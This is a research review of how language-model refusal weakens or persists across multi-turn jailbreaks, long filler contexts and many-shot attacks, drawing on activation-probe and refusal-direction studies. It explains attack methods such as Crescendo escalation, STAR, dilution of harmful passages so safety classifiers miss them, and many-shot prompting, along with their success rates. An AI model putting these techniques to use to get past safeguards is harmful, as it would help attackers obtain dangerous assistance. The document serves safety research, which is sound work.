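In Jordan's experiment, the technique raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general tendency of language models to repeat themselves could be stronger in some models than in others, but it should not reverse. Different starting points can't explain the reversal, because the two models complied at similar rates when asked directly. The mix of requests can't explain it either, because the same split appeared on 29 of the 60 individual requests and the opposite split appeared on none.

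Refusal can sustain itself, as the attractor account requires, only if k is positive. For Opus 5, the rise in compliance after an unrelated refusal corresponds to a k of about −0.7. In the one-variable model, a negative k of this size means that each refusal makes the next one less likely, and any small disturbance changes direction every turn as it dies away. The model then has only one stable refusal rate.

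This doesn't establish a negative k for Claude models in general, because the sign depends on the model and on how the later request relates to the earlier one. Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction to the Opus models, and planted refusals of the same question lowered Opus 4.6's compliance in 3R-Bench.

Models also differ in how readily they continue harmful behaviour. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) showed 17 models a record of three harmful actions and had them choose the next action under neutral instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action in 100 scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one in 76. When the options appeared in other orders, Gemini chose a harmful action in 47% of trials. The paper did not run a matching test of these instructions with a harmless record, so the figures don't show how much of Gemini's behaviour came from the record.

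The variation also occurs outside refusal. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that neutralising a model's own earlier replies changed its later performance in both directions, depending on the model and the task. How a model's earlier replies affect it therefore seems to depend more on its particular training than on a general law of text prediction. An estimate of k from one model and one kind of request may not hold for others.

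## What changes inside a model during a multi-turn jailbreak

A multi-turn jailbreak is a conversation that leads a model, over several turns, to give help it would refuse if asked directly. The requests change as the conversation proceeds, whereas experiments with planted replies keep the final request fixed and change only what comes before it. Research on gradual escalation goes back to Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in 2024. Researchers have since recorded a model's activations during such conversations, which provides evidence on whether refusal weakens turn by turn or stops suddenly.

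### Single requests and whole conversations

Most commercial models fail more often in conversations than on single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 of them for Cisco, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

Some of the difference could arise simply because a conversation gives an attacker more chances. If each try succeeds with probability p, whatever came before, then at least one of n tries succeeds with probability

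1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives the success rates for nine of the models. The last column gives the number of independent tries at the single-prompt rate needed to match the multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 7 |
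| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | – |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | – |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | – |

Ten or fewer independent tries would be enough to produce every increase in the table, even if the earlier conversation had no effect on the model. Real tries aren't independent, and an attacker who adapts should succeed more often than one who repeats the same request. So the context may well matter, but these rates aren't enough to establish that.

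Extra chances can't explain why Amazon's three Nova models moved in the opposite direction. The likely reason is that the two tests used different material. Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for high success rates, and many of the single prompts already contained some kind of manipulation. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't measure how a preceding conversation changes a model's response to the same request.

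Gradual escalation was also the least successful of the five strategies that Conley and Chang compared. It worked 20.0% of the time across all the models, compared with 29.9% for attacks that gave the model a role to play. Success rates varied much more between models, by about 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a gap that is harder to attribute to repeated chances. The model dates from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model played a user who tried to steer the conversation towards harm. The table shows how often Fable 5.1 failed with and without the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app.

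| | Single request | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, no system prompt | 0.10% | 16% |
| Child safety, with system prompt | 0.02% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 0.70% | 40% |
| Suicide and self-harm, with system prompt | 0% | 6% |

At 0.7% per reply, a conversation would need about 73 replies to reach a failure rate of 40%. Stricter grading probably explains part of the gap, because a conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, according to a rubric for that subject. On self-harm, Anthropic also assesses whether the model is supportive, so the 40% probably includes conversations in which the model gave no harmful help. The 40% figure also has a margin of error of 14 points either way.

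Anthropic also had policy experts read the transcripts. They found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", though this was not pervasive. An account of eroding refusal needs to explain this behaviour, but the failure rates combine it with cases where the model never refused in the first place.

### How a model represents a harmful reply

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied Crescendo conversations with Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened with a defence called circuit breakers. This defence trains the model so that its activations on harmful content point at right angles to the original model's. The training is meant to interrupt a harmful reply, sometimes by turning it into nonsense. The defence's developers had found that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded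 only 3.8% of the time on average, but automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model and 64.2% against the original.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then carried out five successful attacks on the hardened model by hand, each on a different subject, and ran both models on the transcripts. To see how the models represented the final harmful reply, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. They gave each model 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn exchanges and recorded the activation at every token of the replies. The probe learned to classify each token as coming from a harmful or benign exchange, and was right for 99.7% of held-out tokens in the original model and 99.9% in the hardened one. These scores may be too high, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token rather than by reply, so tokens from the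 same reply could have been in both the training and test sets.

The main experiment kept the wording of the final reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The model first processed only the last user message and the reply, then the last two turns, the last three, and so on up to the whole conversation. At each length, the researchers measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful.

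In both models, the share tended to fall as Bullwinkel and colleagues added turns. Most of the attacks showed a sharp drop from one turn to two. The exception was an attack about firearms, which the researchers suggest may have been unlike the probe's harmful training examples. Given the whole conversation, the models represented the harmful replies as closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones.

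The researchers added turns from the end backwards, so the sharp drop came when they restored the turn just before the last, not near the start of the conversation. Adding that one turn was usually enough to make a reply register as much less harmful on the probe. A final message often refers back to earlier text, and a detailed reply to an incomplete message is unusual input for a model. Some of the drop might occur because restoring the previous turn makes the exchange ordinary again.

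The experiment doesn't give a refusal rate at each length either, because the models read an existing reply and the probe measured how they represented it. A model could represent the reply as harmful and still have written it, or represent it as harmless and have refused to write it. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harm and refusal partly separately, and this probe comes closer to measuring harm.

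Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in a Crescendo conversation lacks explicit harmful content, so the model stays in a benign region of activation space and keeps complying. By the final turn, the context contains everything needed for a harmful reply, yet the model still represents that reply as benign. If they are right, the model complies from the start and continues as the requests change, so the conversation never has to push it out of a refusing state. A model with strong carryover could behave this way because its earlier compliance would help sustain later compliance, but a model with no carryover could do the same if every message looked harmless in its context.

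Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the same harmful reply after an equally long but unrelated conversation, which would help show how much of the effect comes from escalation. This control is especially important because length can affect refusal even when nobody is pressuring the model. The probe was trained only on single-turn exchanges, so it might classify any reply deep in a conversation as benign. The researchers acknowledge that it may capture some other difference between its training examples and the Crescendo conversations.

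### Whose words the model is reading

A model's own earlier replies could matter both for their content and as a record of what the model has done. Bullwinkel and colleagues separated these by removing the markers that identify the assistant's turns and giving the model the whole history as one user message. The share of harmful tokens barely changed. When the hardened model wrote new replies to these messages, it still gave the harmful answer in four of the five cases.

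This counts against the idea that models comply late in a conversation because they are sticking to their own earlier behaviour. If they were, the same text should have less influence when it comes from the user. Kumaran and colleagues did find such a difference for factual questions, where a model's first answer made it less likely to switch answers only if the first answer appeared to be its own. The two results may not conflict, because a model could infer that an assistant wrote half of a pasted conversation. Five transcripts are also too few to detect a modest effect on refusal.

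In another test, the researchers blocked attention between the model's earlier replies and its final one, while leaving the user's messages visible. In some conversations, the final reply then scored as more harmful on the probe, so the earlier replies had been helping to make it look benign. In others, blocking them made much less difference, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages were the main influence there. Some of the earlier replies' influence may have survived in every case, because user messages that came after them can contain information from them, and the final reply could still attend to those messages.

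Replacing the entire history with a direct harmful request substantially raised the share of harmful tokens in every case, although the reply itself was unchanged. The models could therefore still represent the reply as harmful, but they did so less when the original conversation preceded it.

### The refusal projection from turn to turn

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* examines refusal more directly, by tracking the refusal projection during a jailbreak. Its procedure, STAR, ran conversations of up to seven turns, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the original harmful request). A conversation counted as a safety failure if any reply scored 5. Failure rates ranged from 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five models tested are now old, and the internal measurements come from only one,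 Llama 3 8B.

The researchers computed the refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method and measured the projection onto it at every layer. The table gives their figures for the final layer.

| | Refusal projection | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, asked directly | 2.35 | – |
| Turn 1 | 0.13 | 94% |
| Turn 2 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Turn 3 | −0.008 | 4% |

Nearly all of the fall had happened by the first turn, when the context contained no earlier replies. This doesn't fit the paper's description of a steady decay driven by the model's own compliant replies. The only remaining evidence for a steady decay is three small numbers in descending order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

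The first turn also differed from the direct request in its wording, because a second model had rephrased the request before the conversation began and the first message placed it in a different setting. The fall from 2.35 to 0.13 is therefore between two different inputs. In the one-variable model, this corresponds to a change in h, the effect of the request itself. If past behaviour has no influence (k = 0), a sudden change in h moves the refusal rate to its new level on the next turn, and the rate then stays there. The STAR figures look much like this. They don't rule out a second stable state, because a large enough change in h would also cause an immediate collapse with k = 3. With a smaller change at that k, refusal would continue for a while before collapsing.

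A projection near zero may not indicate damage either. The model may have been responding to a first message that looked acceptable, in which case its refusal mechanism was working normally on a misleading input. The researchers note that harmless conversations about technical subjects or fiction also have low refusal projections, so a monitor can't rely on a threshold alone.

The turn-by-turn numbers come from the final layer, which adds some uncertainty because Arditi and colleagues excluded that layer, among others, from their search for a refusal direction. The overall contrast between STAR and other attacks doesn't depend on the final layer, since their projections also differed at earlier layers, most of all around layer 12.

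Unlike STAR, two other multi-turn attacks left the refusal projection clearly positive even in their strongest conversations. Both attacks still succeeded often. X-Teaming, for example, had a safety failure rate of 85.5% on Llama 3 8B, against 89.0% for STAR. A model can evidently give harmful help even when its refusal projection stays above zero, as Chua and colleagues also found with a single-turn attack.

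### What the history contributes

Later turns contribute to the jailbreak even if most of the internal change comes at the first turn. The STAR researchers tested this on 100 harmful requests by removing one part of the procedure at a time. When they removed the accumulated history, so that each message reached Llama 3 8B on its own, the failure rate fell by 25.5 percentage points, the largest effect of any component. Removing the role assigned to the model lowered the rate by 17.8 points, and removing the rephrasing lowered it by 11.6.

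The history clearly helps the jailbreak, but the researchers go further and conclude that the collapse fundamentally relies on it. With the full procedure, the failure rate for this model and set of requests was 94%. Removing the history lowered that by 25.5 points, so about 69% of requests still led to full compliance when the model could see no earlier turns. The attempts were repeated, which gave the model several chances to fail.

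The projections also don't easily explain the effect of the history, because the later turns account for only 6% of the fall in the refusal projection but for a substantial part of the failures. One possible explanation is that the projection measures whether the model declines the current message, while the score measures how fully it has answered the original request. After the first turn, the model may have stopped refusing without yet saying anything seriously harmful. Later turns could then change the content of its replies without much affecting its tendency to refuse. The history could also work through something other than the refusal direction, perhaps through Zhong and Li's persona direction, but nobody measured a persona projection here.

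In a separate set of tests, the researchers kept the final message fixed and altered the conversation before it. They did the following:

- shuffled the earlier turns
- cut each turn to 30% or 50% of its length
- kept only the last one or two turns
- inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end
- replaced the first turn with a firm refusal

Every change reduced compliance with the final message. Because that message stayed the same, these results are better evidence that context matters than any comparison of failure rates is.

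The researchers take the shuffling result to mean that compliance depends on the path of the conversation and not on its content. In dynamical systems, path dependence normally means that a system can be in different states under the same present conditions, depending on how it got there. Shuffling a conversation doesn't test this, because the model has no memory apart from the text, and changing the order changes the text. The final message may also no longer follow from the messages before it, so a stronger test would compare two orders that both make sense.

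Keeping the last two turns produced less compliance than keeping only the last one. If every compliant turn pushed the model a little further from refusal, two turns should have worked at least as well. The researchers suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise once its beginning is missing. This is plausible, but it would mean that a turn's effect depends on how it fits with the others, which a running total of pressure would not capture.

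The inserted refusals fit the carryover account better. They lowered compliance most when they came late in the conversation or replaced its first turn. The stronger effect of late refusals matches Simhi and colleagues' finding that the last reply matters more than older ones. The effect of replacing the first turn is harder to interpret, since this also deleted whatever that turn had established. Inserted refusals also lowered compliance in 3R-Bench.

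These conversations provide little evidence about whether a model returns to refusal by itself. The STAR procedure retried steps that had made the model more guarded and kept the model's refusals out of the history, so a conversation had little opportunity to drift back towards refusal. Removing the retries lowered the failure rate by 19.7 points, which suggests that such setbacks were common. They might have been signs of a restoring force, but they could equally have been reactions to requests that went too far.

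### A jump or a gradual slide

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* describes the loss of refusal both as a steady drift and as an abrupt phase transition. It bases the claim of an abrupt transition partly on a visualization of the model's activations, which shows one long move from a refusing region to a complying region, then short steps within the complying region.

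The picture was made with t-SNE, a method for displaying points with thousands of coordinates on a flat page. It is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve the distances between points that are far apart. A long move on the page can therefore correspond to a moderate change in the activations, and the gap between two clusters may mean very little. The projections do support the large first step seen in the picture, but the picture can't show that the model crossed a boundary, because t-SNE can separate two groups of activations whether or not anything pulls the model towards either.

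The paper also reports sharp peaks in how well the activations predicted whether the model would go on to comply. These peaks fell at the names of characters introduced in the first message. The researchers regard the names as anchors that trigger a sudden switch into a role. But the peaks show only which words carry the information. Showing a tipping point would require changing a control parameter in small steps, which the researchers did not do.

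Even a sudden drop in the refusal rate wouldn't require a tipping point. In an appendix, the researchers compare each turn to a piece of evidence that makes the model a little more confident that it should comply. Suppose the log-odds of refusing start at 6 and every turn lowers them by 2. The refusal rate then goes from 99.8% to 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. It drops by 76 percentage points in two turns, although every turn has the same effect on the log-odds and there is no second stable state.

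This account fits the projections badly, although it could explain an abrupt change in behaviour. If the projection roughly follows the log-odds, equal pieces of evidence should lower it by equal amounts, but it fell by 2.22, then 0.05, then 0.09. Either the first message supplied nearly all the evidence, or the projection stops responding to evidence once the model is no longer about to refuse.

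Both activation studies are therefore evidence against a slow, even change, at least in the Llama 3 8B models they examined. In the Crescendo conversations, one preceding turn usually made most of the difference to how the model represented a harmful reply. In the STAR conversations, the first message produced most of the measured change. The studies measured different quantities at opposite ends of a conversation, so their results can't be combined into one curve. Finding a threshold would require moving a single request gradually from refusal to compliance, which neither study did.

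A small experiment could at least show why the refusal projection fell at the first STAR turn. Researchers would measure the projection for the original and rephrased requests, each with and without the surrounding role. If rephrasing alone lowered the projection to about 0.1, the fall would be a response to the new wording and would not bear on whether refusal is an attractor. If the original request also scored about 0.1 with the role in place, the context would be responsible. Researchers could then add that context one sentence at a time to see whether refusal weakens gradually or drops suddenly at a particular point.

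## What long but harmless context does to refusal

In a jailbreak conversation, the text gets longer while the user keeps pressing, and either could lower the refusal rate. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh turn with a persistent adversarial user. Some of that fall might have happened even if the added turns had been about a harmless topic such as gardening. To measure the effect of length by itself, researchers add padding, or filler, which is text that makes no case for complying.

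Early work mixed the two effects. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models, all now old, risky instructions with and without related documents averaging 5,424 words. Every model was less safe with the documents. The scoring exaggerated the fall, because a model had to respond safely twice with the documents (once with the instruction before them and once with it after) but only once without them. In a smaller comparison, related documents lowered safety more than unrelated documents or random words of the same length, so the content of the documents also mattered.

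### Padding an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how padding affects agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step jobs in areas such as fraud and disinformation, with harmless counterparts and simulated tools. They used the easiest version, which spells out every step and names the first tool to call. All the models could do these tasks without padding, so if they failed with it, the padding was probably the cause.

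The padding was between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens long and came either before or after the task. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks that the model was told to ignore. The table shows the results for increasing numbers of random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
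| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 40% or lower | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

The paper gives two figures for Grok's final refusal rate, about 10% in the summary and about half the original rate in the results. Either would be a large fall, but it doesn't mean that Grok became willing to do harmful tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 it could no longer do even the harmless ones. A model that can no longer follow its task may stop refusing without starting to help. The one-variable model can't represent this outcome because it treats every reply as either a refusal or compliance.

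The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is equally hard to attribute to growing caution, because its performance on harmless tasks halved over the same range. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its performance was even worse.

A test with no dangerous requests supports their suspicion. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models factual questions about an invented world described in a text of up to 512,000 tokens. As the text approached the most a model could handle, outright refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. A study that counted only refusals would make such a model look safer.

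The position of the padding also limits what we can infer about conversations from the agent experiment. In a long conversation, the accumulated text comes before the latest request, but the published refusal rates are for padding placed after the task. Padding before the task did less damage to the two models that Hadeliya and colleagues compared, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to where the model had to act. But that comparison measured how much of each harmful task the models completed, not how often they refused.

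Harmless filler of up to 64,000 tokens rarely leads most models to comply fully with an explicit harmful request. As a control for another experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 such requests in varying amounts of filler. Averaged over 15 models, the share of safe outcomes was 100% with no filler, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%, while every other model stayed at 89% or above. Some of the safe outcomes may have been cases where the model overlooked the request, since the final question was neutral and only a reply that fully satisfied the harmful request counted as a failure.

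### Adding harmless exchanges

Unlike filler made of documents, conversational filler contains the model's own replies. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), refusals became more common over 20 turns of harmless requests. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course, each with 20 requests. Many requests would look unsafe on their own but were harmless in their scenario. DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant of the four models, complied fully with 70% of requests over the first five turns and 56% over all 20. The second figure includes the first five turns, so the rate for turns 6 to 20 must have been about 51%.

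Length is unlikely to be the cause of the fall in compliance. The models received at most their four most recent replies, so the context stopped gaining replies after the fifth turn, while compliance continued to fall. Yuan and colleagues report that they supplied the scenario at the first turn and afterwards gave only the new request and recent replies. A model at turn 15 may therefore no longer have had the text that made the request harmless. They suggest that unsuitable replies also accumulated and led to further refusals, which would be a form of carryover. But removing the earlier replies generally lowered compliance too, so those replies seem to have raised compliance more than they reduced it.

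In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the activation at the end of the context pointed along the refusal direction, averaged over all the layers, and counted the signal as firing if the average was above zero. The signal fired on 93.0% of 200 harmful requests asked directly and on 89.5% when one harmless exchange on a related topic came first, a difference of seven requests. Most of the drop came from one of the two test sets, where the rate fell from 94% to 88%, while in the other it fell from 92% to 91%.

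The result suggests that a single harmless exchange doesn't remove the signal, although a yes-or-no count could miss a general weakening that left the signal just above zero for most requests. Kwon and colleagues did not report how often the model actually refused after the exchange. A harmless question made all nine models less compliant with Jordan's borderline requests for opinions, so behaviour need not follow the small drop in the signal.

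### Dilution

When a harmful passage becomes a smaller part of the context, it may have less influence on the model's decision. This is called dilution, and it follows from how attention works. At each step, a model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in its context, so adding tokens leaves less for the others unless the model ignores the additions completely. Suppose a harmful passage has n words, the filler has m words, and the model gives each harmful word A times as much attention as a word of filler. The passage then receives this share of the attention:

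share = nA / (nA + m).

When n = 50 and A = 200, the share falls smoothly from 98% with 200 words of filler to 24% with 32,000.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how dilution affects safety classifiers, the models that developers run alongside a chat model to label text as safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore tests detection of harmful content, not refusal by a chat model. The researchers placed short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, they filled the same space by repeating the unsafe passage, which adds length without dilution. The table shows the average share of unsafe texts that 15 classifiers caught.

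| Total length | Unsafe passage in harmless filler | Unsafe passage repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 76% | 85% |
| 32,768 words | 25% | 68% |

Detection fell by 51 percentage points with harmless filler and by 18 with repetition. If the effects of dilution and length add up, length accounts for about a third of the 51-point fall and dilution for the rest. This split is approximate, because a passage repeated hundreds of times is itself strange input. The classifiers' accuracy on safe texts hardly changed on average, so most of them were missing harmful content rather than guessing at random.

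Chen and colleagues also examined the internals of six of the classifiers. As the text grew 128-fold, attention to the unsafe passage fell only by a factor of three to five. The passage therefore still received far more attention than its share of the text, but not enough to offset the filler. The models' preference for the label "unsafe" over "safe" weakened as attention fell. Neither change occurred consistently when the unsafe passage filled the text.

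An intervention supports the same explanation. In texts of 8,000 words or more, the six classifiers caught 48% of the unsafe passages. They caught 70% when the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage. When the researchers instead left only an equal amount of harmless filler visible, the classifiers still labelled 24% of the texts unsafe, so some of the correct detections in long texts may be luck.

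Dilution might also weaken refusal inside chat models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal projection in the open model Qwen3-14B shrank for harmful requests as the reasoning text lengthened, but barely changed for harmless ones. Dilution would explain this, but the content of the reasoning could also have shrunk the projection by changing how the model interpreted the request.

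### A weaker signal or a lost state

The classifiers show that a large fall doesn't require an attractor. A classifier judges each text once, with no earlier decisions of its own to sustain or erode, so its k is zero. Detection still fell from 76% to 25%. It also recovered when Chen and colleagues cut the long texts into short pieces and had the classifiers judge each one separately. At 32,768 words, this raised a combined score for missed cases and false alarms from 40 to 79, close to the 83 they scored on uncut short texts.

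Dilution reduces h, the effect of the request, without changing the model's past behaviour. If k is below 2, the refusal rate returns to its old value once the filler is gone. When a state is pushed out of its basin, by contrast, the model keeps complying after the push has ended, even if the request never changed.

Dilution can still occur in a system with attractors. With k = 3, enough filler could lower h past the tipping point, and the model could then keep complying after the filler is gone. Evidence that a signal weakens with length therefore doesn't show whether a second stable state exists.

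Filler could also weaken k, because the model's earlier refusals and acceptances compete with it for attention, just as the request does. If k fell below 2, only one stable refusal rate would remain, and the model would be less likely to keep refusing or keep complying. Researchers could test this by repeating 3R-Bench's planted-reply experiment with increasing amounts of neutral text between the planted replies and the final request. If filler weakens k, the gap in compliance between planted refusals and planted acceptances should shrink.

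Length is probably a minor factor in the jailbreaks whose internal effects researchers have measured. Most of the fall in the refusal projection during the STAR conversations came with the first message, before there was any history to dilute the request. Those conversations also lasted at most seven turns, whereas nearly all the models Fu and colleagues tested handled a plainly worded request safely in 64,000 tokens of filler. The comparison is loose, because STAR's internal measurements come from the older Llama 3 8B, but it suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its length. Length could matter more for agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a harmful instruction may be a tiny part of what the model reads. At those lengths, researchers would need to check that the model can still do harmless tasks before treating a change in its refusal rate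 as a change in its willingness to help.

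## Whether there is a critical amount of context

Filler makes a context longer without showing the model how to behave. Researchers can instead fill the context with examples of an assistant behaving in a particular way, and use the number of examples as a control parameter. If refusal had a tipping point, the model might switch from refusing to complying at a critical number of examples.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

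*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested contexts with up to 256 invented examples of an assistant answering requests it should have refused. Claude 2.0 still refused new harmful requests after five examples but consistently gave harmful answers after 256. In all five models tested on yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers.

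No effect at 5 examples and a consistent effect at 256 might suggest a threshold somewhere in between. But Anil and colleagues also measured the probability of the harmful answer, which can change long before the model ever gives that answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law,

average of −log P = C n^(−α) + K,

where P is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples. The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. C sets the overall height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches. Each doubling of n shrinks the part above K by the same factor, so no value of n is special.

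If C = 20, α = 1 and K = 0 for a single request, for example, the probability of the harmful answer is 2% after 5 examples, 37% after 20, 78% after 80 and 92% after 256. Someone who tested only 5 and 256 examples would see the harmful answer almost never in the first case and almost always in the second, even though the curve has no threshold.

Harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions followed the same kind of law. Anil and colleagues therefore think that many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a model's ordinary ability to pick up a pattern from examples without changing its weights. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster.

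The topics of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples that were only about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but examples from a wide range of other topics did. Any critical number would therefore depend on which examples the context contains.

A curve can also look like a power law over a limited range without following one throughout. Other researchers had reported a power law for repeated attempts at a request, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the exponent kept changing with the number of attempts.

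### What later training and later models changed

In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, safety training raised the curve but left α almost unchanged. The model needed more examples before it gave harmful answers, but each doubling of their number still had about the same effect. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes this kind of training as merely delaying the jailbreak.

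Changing the prompt worked better. When Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after a prompt with 205 examples, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, so even 205 examples had not made the model's compliance irreversible. Adding examples of refusals at the start instead lowered the rate only to 54%.

Later work found that training can flatten the curve too. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained many bad examples followed by a proper reply. This nearly eliminated harmful or insulting answers at 48 examples, the most they could reliably fit in the context. The training range may explain the different result. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested over roughly the same range. The flattening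 may not last far beyond 48 examples, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that one type of harmful answer would return at about 256.

The original method may also work less well on newer models. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) class it as an attack that relies on fixed prompt templates, and write that many such attacks no longer work on frontier models.

Even on models where many-shot attacks work, success doesn't always rise steadily with the amount of context. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. When the prompt also contained an instruction encouraging harmful answers, success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With a curve like this, several context lengths can give the same success rate, so there is no single critical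 amount.

Kim and colleagues also found that total length mattered more than the number of examples. In the Llama models, harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones or better, so the models can't simply have been copying harmful behaviour. The instruction may explain why these results look so much worse than those of Fu and colleagues, who found that most models handled harmful requests safely in 64,000 tokens of filler.

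### Examples as evidence

We would expect an S-shaped curve if a model uses each example as evidence about how the assistant behaves. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that the assistant complies and that it refuses. Under Bayes' rule, each similar example multiplies the odds that it complies by the same factor, which adds a constant to the log-odds.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into an alternative to the power law. On small models trained on artificial data, the two formulas fitted complete curves about equally well. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062. The researchers also found that chat and safety training had lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but examples could bring that behaviour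 back as readily as before the training.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined examples with activation steering. In their formula, the two simply add:

log-odds of the behaviour = b + a m + γ N^(1−α).

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of examples, and γ scales their effect. The exponent allows later examples to add less evidence. If the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), the total from N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α). When α = 0, every example counts equally, and when α = 0.5, the hundredth counts a tenth as much as the first.

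The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover number,

N* = [−(b + a m)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

For example, if b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering is at 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers it to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25.

In their main experiments, Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would say a given statement, with "Yes" or "No" as the only answers. The examples showed an assistant answering as someone with one of five traits or beliefs, such as psychopathy, narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. The matching answer was "No" for half of the statements, so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything. In another task, the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and the model had to adopt the new labels.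 The study did not test refusals of harmful requests.

In these tasks, researchers can read the probability of a behaviour directly from the model's probability for one answer. But answering "Yes" to an unpleasant statement gives the user no harmful help, and it may not involve the same safeguards as answering a request for a weapon. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that their formula can predict many-shot jailbreaking, which is plausible but would need to be tested on actual refusals.

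### How well the formula fits

The researchers used up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths, averaging over 100 random contexts for each number of examples. They fitted the formula's four constants separately for each model and task, then compared its predictions with held-out results. The table gives the correlations between the two, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly in line.

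| Model and task | All results | Crossover number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five main traits | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, five main traits | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five main traits | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, persona questions | 0.98 | – |
| Swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |
| Traits the model already tended to show | 0.87 | – |

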